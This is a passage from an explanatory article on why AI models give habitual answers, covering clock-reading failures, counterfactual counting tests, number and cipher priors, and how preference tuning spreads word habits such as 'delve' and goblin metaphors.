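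The best evidence for the prior is a comparison within one family of models. The 7B, 32B and 72B versions of Qwen2.5-VL (sizes in billions of parameters) have vision encoders with the same number of parameters. The 72B version read the instrument correctly in 14.5% of all photographs, against 14.6% for the 7B version, but it answered "10:10" three times as often. Lin and colleagues suggest that a larger language model does not improve the model's vision, and that what it has learned about likely answers can sometimes lead to a wrong reading.

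Size alone can't be the reason, because the 32B version answered "10:10" slightly less often than the 7B version. Encoders of the same size can also differ in what they have learned, since developers usually train at least part of the encoder together with the language model. A cleaner test would attach the same frozen encoder to language models of different sizes and train each on the same pictures.

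The seven models that answered "10:10" most often for photographs all gave that answer less often for computer-made clocks. GPT-5's share of such answers fell from 20.3% to 6.3%. This drop is harder to explain by poor perception alone, because most models read the computer-made dials less accurately. If they answered "10:10" whenever they could not see the hands, they should have done so more often for those dials.

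The most likely reason is the shortcut suggested earlier, where a model associates the general look of a watch advert with 10:10. A plain computer-drawn dial doesn't have that look. This is still a guess, partly because the accuracy figures cover all dials, not only clocks. Pasting the same hands onto different backgrounds would test it.

Other results suggest a problem with perception. The two Llama 4 models almost never answered "10:10", but they read dials no more accurately than Qwen2.5-VL-72B. As with the image generators, removing the default would not be enough to fix the errors.

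GPT-5 is a more typical case. It answered "10:10" for about a fifth of the photographed clocks. If it read clocks about as well as it read other dials, it got roughly four-fifths of them wrong, and "10:10" accounted for about a quarter of those errors. Lin and colleagues attribute most errors on instruments to small mistakes in locating the pointer, such as reading one tick mark to the left or right.

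Unusual or poor pictures are only part of the cause. Researchers at IPTC, a research centre at the Universidad Politécnica de Madrid, found that models failed on clocks even in basic, controlled conditions (IPTC, 2026). On ClockBench, models scored lowest on clocks with Roman numerals (3.2% correct) or numerals arranged in a circle (4.5%), and highest on clocks with only an hour hand (23.6%), for which Safar allowed larger errors.

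On this evidence, weak perception is the more widespread problem, and the prior influences which wrong answers a model gives. Qwen2.5-VL-72B is an exception, because most of its failures are the same wrong answer.

### Swapped hands

A plausible reason models misreport the time is that they confuse the two hands, an error that is easy to make and changes the answer by hours. Choi and colleagues tested this on the 5,247 test pictures in TickTockVQA, their collection of real clocks. They first used the normal scoring, which counts an answer as right if the hour is correct and the minutes are within two of the true value. They then rescored the same answers, also accepting the time the clock would show with its hands swapped.

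| Model, before any training on clocks | Hour right | Minutes right | Whole time right | Whole time right, accepting swapped hands | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 11B | 11.5% | 8.6% | 1.4% | 2.0% | 157 minutes |
| Gemma 3 12B | 13.0% | 10.6% | 2.1% | 3.1% | 156 minutes |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 17.7% | 22.4% | 6.0% | 7.3% | 149 minutes |

Counting answers that swapped the hour and minute hands as correct raised Llama's accuracy only from 1.41% to 2.02%. A random guess has a 1 in 12 chance of getting the hour right and a 5 in 60 chance of getting the minutes right, so it gets the whole time right about 0.7% of the time. Accepting a second answer would therefore raise a random guesser's accuracy by about 0.7 points. Llama gained about 0.6 points, so the increase is not good evidence that it swapped the hands.

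The same reasoning applies to the minutes. Llama's accuracy on minutes rose from 8.6% to 16.9% when answers with the hands swapped were also accepted. A guesser's accuracy would rise from 8.3% to around 16%, so one would expect a similar increase from a model that got almost no information from the minute hand. The increase therefore doesn't confirm that the model confuses the hands, although Choi and colleagues interpret it that way.

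Qwen2.5-VL-7B gained 1.2 points on the whole time, about half a point more than guessing would give. Some of its errors are probably swaps. The test may also miss some swaps, because if a model swaps the hands and also misjudges their angles by ten degrees, its reading matches neither answer. But swaps can be a model's main problem only if it locates both hands reasonably well, and these models seldom did.

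The average errors were also not far below the 180 minutes expected from random guesses, ranging from 149 to 162 minutes for the three models in the table and two others that Choi and colleagues tested without further training. A model that always gave the same answer would also average 180 minutes on clocks showing times spread evenly round the dial, so a large average error cannot distinguish guessing from a fixed default. However, when plotted against the true times, Llama's answers bunched together instead of scattering, which indicates a bias towards certain times.

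The pictures are hard, since they include small clocks in the background of film scenes. But Yang and colleagues' specialised clock-reading system got 18.5% of the same test right, three times the score of the best general model, so the pictures contain information that the general models either did not extract or did not use.

### What the vision encoder keeps

Information about the position of the clock's hands might be lost in the vision encoder, or it might reach the language model and have no effect on the answer. Researchers can check which happens by examining the numbers the model uses to represent the picture before it answers.

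Hu, Yu and colleagues (2026) did this for Qwen3-VL-4B, a small open model, in *State Beyond Appearance*. They generated the clock images by computer, which let them change the camera angle and lighting without changing the time, or move the hands slightly and leave everything else alone. A good representation would place pictures of the same time close together, however different they looked, and keep pictures of neighbouring times apart.

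The model's representation only partly separated pictures by the time they showed. For each picture, the researchers found the one with the most similar features, which showed the same time in 77% of cases. But pictures of the same time did not form clear groups. They scored 0.07 on a scale from −1 to 1, where 1 means compact, well-separated groups. Pictures at 12:00 and 12:01 were hard to distinguish. The minute hand moves 6 degrees between those two times, and the hour hand moves half a degree.

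Hu and colleagues conclude that the features reflect a picture's appearance more than the time it shows. In their tests, models also became less accurate as the camera tilted or the lighting changed, even though the clock's hands hadn't moved.

This explains small errors better than large ones. If the encoder makes 12:00 look like 12:01, the answer should be wrong by a minute. The same kind of confusion should not turn 2:35 into 10:10, where both hands are more than 100 degrees from their true positions. The 77% figure also suggests that the features contain a fair amount of information about the time. So the large errors may arise later, when the language model turns the features into an answer.

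Studies of other visual tasks support that possibility. In *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2025), Stephanie Fu and colleagues compared the answers of vision-language models with answers taken directly from the output of the models' own vision encoders, on tasks such as judging which of two points is closer to the camera. The full models did much worse, sometimes close to chance, and the researchers concluded that the language model was failing to use visual information available to it.

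Reading a clock requires distinguishing angles more finely than most of those tasks do, so the result may not carry over. Researchers could check by training a small, simple program to predict the time from the encoder's output alone. If the program read clocks much better than the full model, the language model would be failing to use information from the encoder. The encoder would be the weak point if both did equally badly.

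### Extra reasoning time

Many recent models can write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, but in 2025 this did little to help them read clocks. OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, got three of the 62 clocks in the test by Saxena and colleagues right, against five for GPT-4o, which answers directly. Reasoning did help with questions about calendars, where the hard part was arithmetic. On questions such as the weekday of the 153rd day of the year, o1 got 80% right and GPT-4o 43%.

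Lin and colleagues tested six models on MeasureBench, both with reasoning switched off and with reasoning limited to 10,240 tokens. With reasoning, accuracy improved very little, and for some models it fell. Reasoning also did not reliably weaken the ten-past-ten default. Gemini 2.5 Flash's share of "10:10" answers on photographed clocks fell from 4.2% to 2.5%, but the share for InternVL3.5-8B, an open model, rose from 3.4% to 12.7%, or from 4 to 15 of the 118 pictures.

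On the ClockBench leaderboard that Qwen3-VL 235B led, versions that reason less outscored those that reason more by even wider margins. The "Instruct" version of Qwen3-VL 235B scored 39.4% and the "Thinking" version 14.4%. GPT-5 Chat scored 32.8%, and GPT-5 High, which reasons at length, scored 11.1%. The versions may also differ in their training, so the gaps don't prove that reasoning lowered the scores.

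The results may be poor because written reasoning can only work with what the model has already taken from the picture. In one MeasureBench example, an ammeter's needle pointed to 20 amperes. GPT-5 considered 26, 27 and 28 before settling on 26. It had misjudged the needle's position at the start, and counting the tick marks more carefully did not help.

In the 2026 results, the model that Illingworth reports at the top of ClockBench has "Max" in its name, which presumably refers to its highest reasoning setting. Extensive reasoning is therefore compatible with a much better score than any model achieved in 2025. Reasoning may not be the cause of the improvement, because newer models probably also have better vision encoders and more training on clocks and dials. Running GPT-5.6 Sol on the same clocks at several reasoning settings would show how much the extra reasoning contributes.

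## The same bias with altered objects, puzzles and numbers

Misreading clocks is one case of a more general failure, in which a model gives the usual answer instead of the right one. Almost every dog in the training data has four legs, so a model can answer "four" without counting and nearly always be right. Researchers distinguish counting from recall with counterfactual tests, which change one familiar detail so that the usual answer is wrong.

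### Five-legged animals and four-striped shoes

For *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) made 464 test pictures, each in three sizes. They had an image generator draw well-known animal species from the side and add one leg, and kept 23 birds with three legs and 68 mammals with five. They also added a fourth stripe to the Adidas logo on shoes and made similar changes to car badges, national flags and game boards. People checked the generated pictures and threw out any that were unclear.

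The researchers asked five models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini) neutral questions, such as how many legs the animal has. All five first answered every question about 66 ordinary pictures correctly. On the test pictures, their average accuracy was 17%, and 76% of their answers were the familiar ones, such as four legs for a five-legged puma. The researchers later ran the same test on GPT-5, which did better but still gave the familiar answer 57% of the time.

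| Subject | What the researchers changed | Accuracy, average of five models | Accuracy, GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | One leg added | 2.1% | 4.8% |
| Car and shoe logos | One element altered, such as a stripe added | 6.1% | 15.0% |
| Flags | One star or stripe added or removed | 9.3% | 25.8% |
| Chess and xiangqi pieces | One piece removed or replaced | 26.3% | 84.7% |
| Game boards | One row or column added or removed | 2.3% | 18.2% |
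| Optical illusions | Half the pictures altered so that the well-known answer is wrong | 50.9% | 48.5% |
| Patterned grids | One cell that breaks the pattern | 22.4% | 18.2% |

The 17% average overstates how well the models did, because the questions about illusions have yes-or-no answers and guessing would get half of them right. Without the illusions, the five models averaged about 11%.

With logos, the models relied more on their prior expectations when the visual evidence was weaker. They got 17.6% of the shoe logos right but only 0.4% of the car badges, which fill much less of the picture.

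Vo and colleagues invented the patterned grids for the test, so no model could have learned the patterns from the web. More than half of the wrong answers still matched the pattern in the surrounding cells. A model can therefore take its default answer from the rest of the picture, and such an error is not an inherited bias.

### What the vision encoder passes on

It is unclear whether models misread clocks because the vision encoder loses the position of the hands or because the language model fails to use it. Vo and colleagues investigated the same question for animals' legs. They trained a simple classifier on the output of the vision encoder in LLaVA-OneVision, a small open model, to tell four-legged mammals from five-legged ones. The classifier was right 95% of the time. The full model was right 50% of the time, no better than chance, and answered "four" for 99% of the five-legged animals.

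This suggests that the encoder passed on information about the extra leg and the language model didn't use it. But the classifier was trained on thousands of generated pictures, and it may have learned to recognise traces the image generator leaves when it adds a leg. The full model was also only 66% accurate at telling four plain rectangles from five, even though rectangles have no usual number. So some of its trouble with legs was probably ordinary difficulty with counting.

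In another experiment, Vo and colleagues removed the backgrounds from the altered pictures. The five main models' accuracy rose from 17% to 38%, and the share of familiar answers fell from 76% to 35%, while other wrong answers rose from about 7% to 27%. The models gave the familiar answer much less often without the background, but about half of the answers that replaced it were still wrong, because the models counted badly, which their familiar answers had hidden.

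### Retests on models from 2026

In *CounterCount*, Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on 16 newer models with new pictures. They used an image generator to make 554 pairs, each consisting of an ordinary picture and a copy with a different number of some part, such as a rabbit with four ears. They kept most of the numbers small so that counting itself would be easy. The models chose from four answers, with reasoning switched off.

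On average, the models got 91.6% of the ordinary pictures right and 49.5% of the altered ones. People scored 98.9% and 97.5%, but those scores are based on the majority answer of 25 people, and one person would probably do slightly worse. The familiar number accounted for 77% of the models' errors on altered pictures, compared with about a third if the errors had been spread evenly across the three wrong options.

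Anthropic's Sonnet 5 had the highest score of any model on the ordinary pictures, 96.9%, but got only 47.5% of the altered ones right. A high score on ordinary pictures is weak evidence that a model counts, because recalling the usual number gives the same answers.

Recognising the animal or object from its picture seems to trigger the default. Replacing "parrot" with "animal" in the question made almost no difference. When Alzahrani and colleagues blurred everything except the parts to be counted, accuracy on the altered pictures rose by 4.3 percentage points. That is much less than the 21 points Vo and colleagues gained by removing backgrounds, perhaps because a sharp wing or leg is often enough to identify a bird.

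Letting four open models reason raised their average accuracy on altered pictures by only 3.8 points. Vo and colleagues found that the accuracy of o3, o4-mini and Grok-4 rose to about 40% as their reasoning got longer, then fell. They call the decline overthinking, but models may also reason for longer about the pictures that are hardest for them, which would produce the same curve.

The two tests aren't directly comparable, because a guesser would get 25% on a question with four options and much less on an open one. One sign of a large improvement on the original test is that AnotherWrapper (2026), a site that compares AI models, listed ByteDance's Seed 2.1 Pro at 83.6% in October 2026. The figure is second-hand, and few other developers may have reported a score, since ByteDance's models also held the next two places. Vo and colleagues have also published their pictures, so newer models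 may have been trained on them.

### Round readings and favourite digits

Models can also favour certain numbers. In *Do Vision-Language Models Measure Up?*, Lin and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-VL-7B's answers with the true readings of measuring instruments between 0 and 100. The true readings were spread fairly smoothly over the range, but the model's answers peaked clearly at multiples of ten. The researchers attribute the peaks to the language model's strong prior towards round numbers, which appear far more often than others in its training data.

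Some of these peaks might come from rounding rather than from the prior. Many gauges have printed numbers only at the tens, and someone who sees a pointer near the 20 might reasonably answer 20. Rounding would put most of the answers close to the true value. If the model often answered 20 when the pointer was at 70, the prior would be the better explanation. Plotting each answer against its true reading would show which is more common.

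A similar error can occur with text alone. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 to count a row of 30 letters, and it correctly answered 30. It also answered 30 for a row of 29. They point out that the number 30 is much more common in text than 29.

Requests for a random number show the prior most directly, because the prompt contains no evidence about which number to choose. In the *B-score* tests, GPT-4o chose 7 about 40% of the time even at the highest temperature, whereas a fair choice among ten digits would produce it 10% of the time. If 100 digits were chosen fairly, there would be only about a 2% chance of getting more than 16 sevens. People asked for a random digit also tend to say 7, so the model may have learned the preference from them.

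The error appears only over many requests, as it does when a model draws clocks without being asked for a particular time. It matters if someone uses the model to pick raffle winners or generate test data.

### One cipher in a common and a rare version

McCoy and colleagues tested whether training a model to predict the next word affects its performance on tasks unrelated to predicting text. They compared common and rare versions of the same task, chosen to be equally complex.

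One of the tasks was to decode a shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. A shift of 13 turns "Well" into "Jryy", and a shift of 12 turns it into "Iqxx". Decoding means counting back the same number of places, so a shift of 12 should be no harder to decode than a shift of 13. But people on the internet have long used the shift of 13 to hide jokes and spoilers, and McCoy and colleagues estimate that it is over 100 times as common in web text as the shift of 12.

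In one example, GPT-4 correctly decoded a sentence about something that "was not exactly planned from the beginning" when the shift was 13. Given the same sentence with a shift of 12, it produced the fluent but unrelated answer "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

GPT-4 showed a similar bias in arithmetic. It correctly multiplied 328 by 9/5 and added 32, which is the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. When asked to multiply 328 by 7/5 and add 31, it answered 457.6 instead of 490.2. In Pig Latin, a children's word game that rearranges the sounds of English words, it translated 42% of sentences correctly under the most common rules and 23% under a rare variant.

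These gaps don't prove that models replaced the right answer with a common one. A model may have had little practice with a shift of 12, and 457.6 is not a common answer. Changing the message while keeping the task the same gives better evidence. With shift ciphers, GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the right answer was a likely sequence of words, but only 13% when it was an unlikely one. The decoding steps were the same in both cases, so the model was favouring plausible text.

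McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, tested a preview version of OpenAI's reasoning model o1 on some of the same tasks. The model did about equally well on the common and rare versions, whereas the older models had shown large gaps between the two on at least some tasks.

However, o1 may have scored too highly for any remaining gap to show. The researchers therefore made two of the tasks harder. In one, o1 had to sort words that all began with "i", so the first letter didn't help. It did substantially better at alphabetical order than at the reverse. In the other, which used less likely messages, it did better at the shift of 13 than at the shift of 12.

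Even when accuracy was nearly the same, o1 could need more reasoning for the rare version of a task. It formed acronyms from the first letters of words with 100% accuracy and from the second letters with 99.9%, but used far more reasoning tokens for the second letters. Its accuracy also still depended heavily on how likely the answer was. On shift ciphers, it ranged from 47% for the least likely messages to 92% for the most likely.

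Models have improved a great deal since then, and these scores are now mainly of historical interest. Many current models can write and run a short program, which shifts letters by 12 as easily as by 13. McCoy and colleagues suggested this as a possible remedy, but it works only if the model runs a program when one is needed. When Vo and colleagues tested o4-mini in ChatGPT, where it could crop and enlarge pictures, it used these tools for only 30% of the questions. It answered about 52% of those questions correctly, compared with 25% of all the questions.

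### A riddle that contains its own answer

In a well-known riddle, a boy and his father are in a car crash and the father dies. At the hospital the surgeon says, "I can't operate on this boy. He is my son." The listener has to explain how this is possible, and the answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. The riddle works because many people assume that a surgeon is a man.

Suppose someone changes the puzzle so that a boy is in a car crash, and at the hospital the surgeon, who is the boy's father, says he can't operate because the boy is his son. What is the surgeon's relationship to the boy? The question now contains the answer, but most of its wording is the same as in the original, and in the training data that wording is nearly always followed by "mother". Shelly Soffer and colleagues tried a change like this in *Pitfalls of large language models in medical ethics reasoning* (2025),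 and some models still answered that the surgeon was the mother.

Bayes' rule shows why this error is more surprising than a misread clock. Even if the original riddle makes "mother" a thousand times as probable as "father", the phrase "who is the boy's father" should outweigh that, because it would hardly ever appear if the surgeon were the mother. A model that misreads a clock may have extracted too little information about the hands, but here the model receives the decisive words as clearly as all the others. It must be giving them too little weight, perhaps because the familiar wording around them is enough to identify the riddle.

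A model that gets this version right may still have the bias. Altered versions of the surgeon riddle are now common online, so newer models can learn their answers too. A fair test needs a change that nobody has published.

### Whether larger models do better

A larger model is usually more capable, but it also memorizes more of its training data, so it could be either less or more likely to give the usual answer.

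Early results on text suggested that this bias could grow with model size. In *Inverse Scaling* (2023), Ian McKenzie and colleagues collected 11 tasks on which larger language models did worse than smaller ones, and identified strong priors as one of the causes. When asked to end the famous saying "Absence makes the heart grow" with "heavy", for example, larger models were more likely to write the usual "fonder". But when Jason Wei and colleagues ran the 11 tasks on models trained with about five times as much computing power, in *Inverse Scaling Can Become U-Shaped* (2022), performance kept getting worse with size on only four of them. On six, it fell at first and then recovered.

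Tests with altered pictures also disagree. Vo and colleagues compared two sizes of two open models:

| Model | Familiar answers | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 52.6% | 16.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 67.9% | 13.9% |
| Pixtral-12B | 59.0% | 12.2% |
| Pixtral-Large (124B) | 72.3% | 13.6% |

In both families, the larger model gave the familiar answer more often, but accuracy changed little because the extra errors mostly replaced other errors. The 7B and 72B versions of Qwen2.5-VL differed in the same way on clocks.

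Alzahrani and colleagues found the opposite in most of the open families they tested, including newer versions of Qwen, where larger models gave fewer familiar answers and more correct ones. Gemma 3 was the exception. The difference may be because newer models have better vision, which gives a larger language model more reliable information. The tests also differed in their pictures and in whether they offered a choice of answers, so testing both generations of Qwen on the same pictures would be more informative.

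A model's training can matter more than its size. Moondream-2B, a small model trained to mark the position of each object it counts, got 74% of Vo and colleagues' altered animals right, while the five much larger commercial models averaged 2%. However, it did no better than those models on game boards and got none of the patterned grids right. Among the 2026 models, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.8-27B, two open models with around 30 billion parameters, scored 65% and 62% on altered pictures, well above Sonnet 5, which is presumably larger.

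### When the usual answer is the better guess

Relying on the prior is often sensible, and a model that ignored it would make more mistakes on ordinary pictures. Suppose a model can count legs correctly in 90% of pictures, and a share $a$ of the animals it meets have an unusual number. If it always reports its count, it is right 90% of the time. If it always gives the usual number, it is right in a share $1-a$ of cases. The usual number is the better policy whenever

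$$1 - a > 0.9, \quad \text{that is,} \quad a < 0.1$$

In Vo and colleagues' animal pictures, $a$ was 1. Among real dogs it is tiny.

The best policy is to combine the prior with the evidence in the picture, giving the prior less weight when the picture is clearer. Say that one dog in 500 has three legs, so the prior odds are 499 to 1 in favour of four. In a blurred photograph, the model seems to see three legs. If it would see three on 90% of three-legged dogs and 5% of four-legged ones, the evidence favours three by 18 to 1, but four is still more likely, by about 28 to 1. In a sharp photograph from a good angle, a four-legged dog might look three-legged only once in 10,000 times. The evidence then favours three by 9,000 to 1, and the model should answer three.

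The same applies to partly hidden objects. A dog standing side-on often has one leg behind another, so the right answer to how many legs it has is four even if only three are visible. This may help to explain why the models Alzahrani and colleagues tested gave the familiar number for about 65% of pictures with a part removed, but for only 22% to 36% of those with parts added. A missing leg might be hidden, but an extra one can't be explained that way. However, the researchers had checked that the edited area was fully visible, and people had almost no trouble with the pictures, so the models were relying on the prior more than the pictures justified.

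The prior helps with text for the same reason. GPT-4 decoded likely messages far more accurately than unlikely ones, and most messages people send are likely. If a few letters are garbled, a model can restore them by favouring ordinary sentences.

Sometimes only the unusual case matters. A model that always answered "four" when asked how many legs a dog has would be right about 499 dogs in every 500, but it would not help a vet searching photographs for three-legged dogs.

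## How preference tuning and model-written data add habits

Some habits are weak or absent after pre-training, the first stage of training, and become noticeable only later. A model can learn the ten-past-ten default during pre-training, because it probably comes from photographs that people published. Models' frequent use of the word "delve" is harder to explain this way, because the word was rare in the kinds of text they first learn from. Habits like this can come from the ratings that developers use to tune a model, or from training on text that other models wrote.

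### Raters who prefer familiar text

Preference tuning makes a model favour answers that people rate highly. If people slightly prefer familiar wording to unfamiliar wording of the same quality, the model will learn that preference too. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) calls people's preference for familiar wording typicality bias and argues that it is a major reason tuned models repeat themselves.

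For a given prompt, they describe the rating, or reward, for an answer $y$ as

$$r(y) = u(y) + \alpha \log q_0(y)$$

plus some noise. Here $u(y)$ is how good the answer really is, and $q_0(y)$ is the probability the model gave it before preference tuning, which serves as a measure of how typical it is. The number $\alpha$ is the weight that raters give to familiarity.

A model that only chased high rewards could drift into strange text, so developers subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Training then tries to maximise

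$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}\big[r(y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, q_0)$$

where $q$ is the tuned model, KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Writing the divergence out as a sum turns the whole expression into

$$-\beta \sum_y q(y) \log \frac{q(y)}{q_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}$$

Apart from a constant, this is $-\beta$ times the divergence between $q$ and a distribution proportional to $q_0\,e^{r/\beta}$. It is largest when the divergence is zero, so the best tuned model is that distribution. Substituting the formula for the reward gives

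$$q^*(y) \propto q_0(y)^{\gamma}\, e^{u(y)/\beta}, \qquad \gamma = 1 + \frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

The last factor is the same for all equally good answers, so it cancels. Tuning therefore raises their original probabilities to the power $\gamma$ and rescales them to add up to 1. The exponent is above 1 whenever raters favour familiar text. If $\gamma$ is 2, a 60/40 split becomes about 69/31, the same as sampling at a temperature of 0.5. If $\gamma$ is 5, the split becomes about 88/12.

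Unlike a lower temperature, preference tuning changes the model itself, so the tuned model still gives the narrower range of answers at a temperature of 1.

To test whether $\alpha$ is above zero, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers for correctness and overall helpfulness. They compared 6,874 pairs of answers, where both answers in a pair responded to the same prompt and had equal correctness scores. People tended to rate the more typical answer as more helpful. The estimated $\alpha$ was 0.57 when one untuned model was used to measure typicality and 0.65 when another was used, both well above zero.

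This is good evidence that the effect exists, but it doesn't show how much narrowing to expect. The researchers measured typicality per token, whereas the formula uses the probability of the whole answer, and developers choose different values of $\beta$. Two equally correct answers can also differ in quality, and if the more typical one is often clearer, part of the estimated $\alpha$ reflects clarity rather than typicality.

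### Which stage reduces variety

Zhang and colleagues also measured variety after each training stage of Tulu 3, an open family of models whose developer released a copy from every stage. They had the models continue poems and scored variety as 100% minus the average similarity between the continuations. The pre-trained model scored 45.4%. The score fell to 20.8% after fine-tuning on example answers and to 10.8% after preference tuning.

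Each stage roughly halved the variety, so preference tuning can't be the only cause. The formula doesn't cover the fine-tuning stage, which removed more variety in absolute terms. However, *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) summarises work by Liu in which fine-tuning preserved variety and preference tuning reduced it. How much each stage reduces variety may depend on the model, the fine-tuning examples or the measure of variety.

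Replacing human raters with models might not solve the problem. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) cites research in which language models used as judges preferred text they found easy to predict, regardless of who wrote it. It also reports that post-training makes a model's own writing more predictable but barely changes its preferences as a judge.

### Asking for several answers at once

Zhang and colleagues propose a remedy called verbalized sampling, which needs no further training. For example, the user asks for five jokes about coffee with a probability for each, instead of asking for one joke. The user can also ask only for unusual answers, such as those with a probability below 0.10. They reason that the most typical reply to a request for one joke is a well-known joke, whereas the most typical reply to a request for several jokes with probabilities is a range of different ones.

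In creative writing, the prompting method made outputs 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied as asking directly did. When people rated how much pairs of outputs differed, on a scale from 1 to 4, the average rose from 1.90 to 2.39 for poems, from 2.74 to 3.06 for stories and from 1.83 to 3.01 for jokes. The preference-tuned version of Tulu kept about two-thirds of the pre-trained model's variety with the method, and less than a quarter without it. Larger models gained more variety than small ones and lost less quality.

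The probabilities may contribute little. Asking for five jokes without probabilities already scored 2.93, though this simpler request helped much less for poems and stories. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared verbalized sampling with a plain request for all the answers to a question. When GPT-4o gave as many as 100 answers to simple questions, the plain request covered 92.8% of the possible answers and the original verbalized-sampling prompt covered 77.6%. The verbalized-sampling prompt was a system prompt (a standing instruction that comes before the user's message). A plain request in the same position covered only 76.3%, so the position of the request mattered more than the probabilities.

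The method also restores the skew of the pre-training data. When asked directly to name a US state, models kept giving California and Texas. When Claude 4 Sonnet was asked to give states with probabilities, its figures closely matched how often each name occurs in RedPajama, a public collection of training text. This makes the answers more varied, but the 50 states are still not equally likely. If a habit was already in the pre-training data, as the clock default probably was, recovering the original probabilities would leave the bias in place.

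### How models came to use "delve"

The word "delves" occurred 0.21 times per million words in biomedical abstracts in PubMed from 2020 and 14.38 times per million in those from early 2024. Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, identified 21 words with a similar rise, including "intricate" and "underscores". ChatGPT overused all 21, and no scientific development explained their rise. When ChatGPT-3.5 wrote new abstracts from summaries of 10,000 abstracts from 2020, it used "delves" 183 times per million words.

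Pre-training data don't seem to explain why ChatGPT used "delves" so often. OpenAI has not published its training data, so Juzek and Ward checked likely sources. They found "delves" 3.2 times per million words in abstracts of scientific preprints, 0.8 times in a collection made up mostly of news, and 0.5 times in Wikipedia. A model that matched these frequencies would use the word far less than ChatGPT did.

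A popular theory was that ChatGPT learned "delve" from raters in countries such as Nigeria, where the word is supposedly more common. Juzek and Ward found no support for this in samples of English from around the world. But most of the samples contain only about a million words each, so a word as rare as "delve" would appear about once in each of them, and the test was too small to rule the theory out.

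Comparing a model before and after post-training is more informative. Juzek and Ward measured how hard the abstracts were for two versions of Meta's Llama 2 to predict. For the pre-trained version, ChatGPT's abstracts were slightly harder to predict than those by people (1.633 against 1.616), but for the chat version they were clearly easier (0.886 against 1.051). Both versions have the same architecture, so post-training probably made the difference. The measure covers the whole text, however, so the difference might reflect features other than these words.

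In a follow-up study, *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025), the same researchers gave the pre-trained and post-trained versions of Llama 3.2 the first halves of 9,853 abstracts and had them write the rest. Between the pre-trained and post-trained versions, the frequency of "underscore" rose from 4.3 to 124.9 per million words, and that of "nuanced" from 0.6 to 51.4. The post-trained version used 814 words significantly more often than the pre-trained one, and 813 of those were also more frequent than in the original human text. This is strong evidence that, at least in Llama, much of the overuse begins after pre-training.

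It is less certain that raters caused models to overuse words such as "delve". In Juzek and Ward's first experiment, 201 people in India chose between abstracts with and without these words, and the results were inconclusive. When "delve" was in the first sentence, participants preferred the other abstract, perhaps because they already associated the word with AI.

For the second experiment, the researchers recruited 400 people, mostly in Africa, and excluded nearly half, mainly for failing attention checks. The rest chose the abstract with more of the suspect words 52.4% of the time. Juzek and Ward report this as highly significant, but their main test treats all 4,039 choices as independent, although each person made up to 20. Their other analysis allows for differences between people and between abstracts, and its published figures imply a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points.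 On that basis, 52.4% is about 1.5 standard errors above an even split, which is not statistically significant. The very small p-value they give for this analysis comes from comparing the average with zero instead of one half. They also removed every text containing "delve" or any of the other 20 words from the first study, so the experiment did not test "delve" itself.

If the preference is real, tuning could turn it into a large habit, even if it is too small for a rater to notice. In the usual model of ratings, the difference in reward between two answers is the logarithm of the odds that a rater picks one over the other. A preference of 52.4% gives a difference of $\log(0.524/0.476)$, or about 0.096. Tuning multiplies the odds of the preferred text by $e^{0.096/\beta}$. For example, this factor is about 2.6 if $\beta$ is 0.1 and about 120 if $\beta$ is 0.02.

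The favourite words also change from one version to the next. GPT-4o mini used "delves" about 23 times per million words, far less than ChatGPT-3.5, but it used "underscore" 1,365 times per million, up from 18. Raters may have started to penalise "delve", or OpenAI may have intervened.

Other habits of style may have the same origin. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026) suggests that preference tuning is probably the main reason models keep correcting themselves for emphasis, as in "not a setback but a lesson". The paper acknowledges that this is an inference, because it did not compare models before and after tuning.

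### OpenAI's goblins

Developers can investigate a habit more thoroughly than outsiders can because they can search their own training data. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why its models kept mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, the word "goblin" became 175% more common in ChatGPT's answers, and "gremlin" 52% more common. The increase was larger with GPT-5.4.

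"Nerdy", one of several personalities that users could choose for ChatGPT, produced only 2.5% of the answers but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". On average, a Nerdy answer therefore contained about 78 times as many mentions as an answer without that personality.

OpenAI had trained this personality with a reward for a playful style, which unintentionally favoured mentions of goblins and gremlins. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, the reward tended to score answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than other answers to the same tasks.

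Goblins also appeared in answers from ChatGPT's other personalities, although the reward applied only when the prompt asked for the Nerdy style. During training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion with or without that request. OpenAI concluded that the habit had spread from the Nerdy style to other answers. The company also reuses some of its models' answers as examples for later fine-tuning, and it found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. In the same search, it also found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

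OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. But OpenAI had begun training GPT-5.5 before it found the cause, and that model mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 despite never having a Nerdy personality. OpenAI added an instruction to Codex, its coding tool, not to mention such creatures unless they were "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" (reproduced by Willison, 2026).

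OpenAI is describing its own product here, and it reports relative increases without saying how often "goblin" appeared overall. It also does not report comparing models trained with and without the reward. Still, the evidence that the reward favoured these words is more direct than anything available for "delve". The habit began with a reward rather than a skew in collected data, but once the model's answers became fine-tuning examples, later models could inherit it from the data.

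### When output returns as training data

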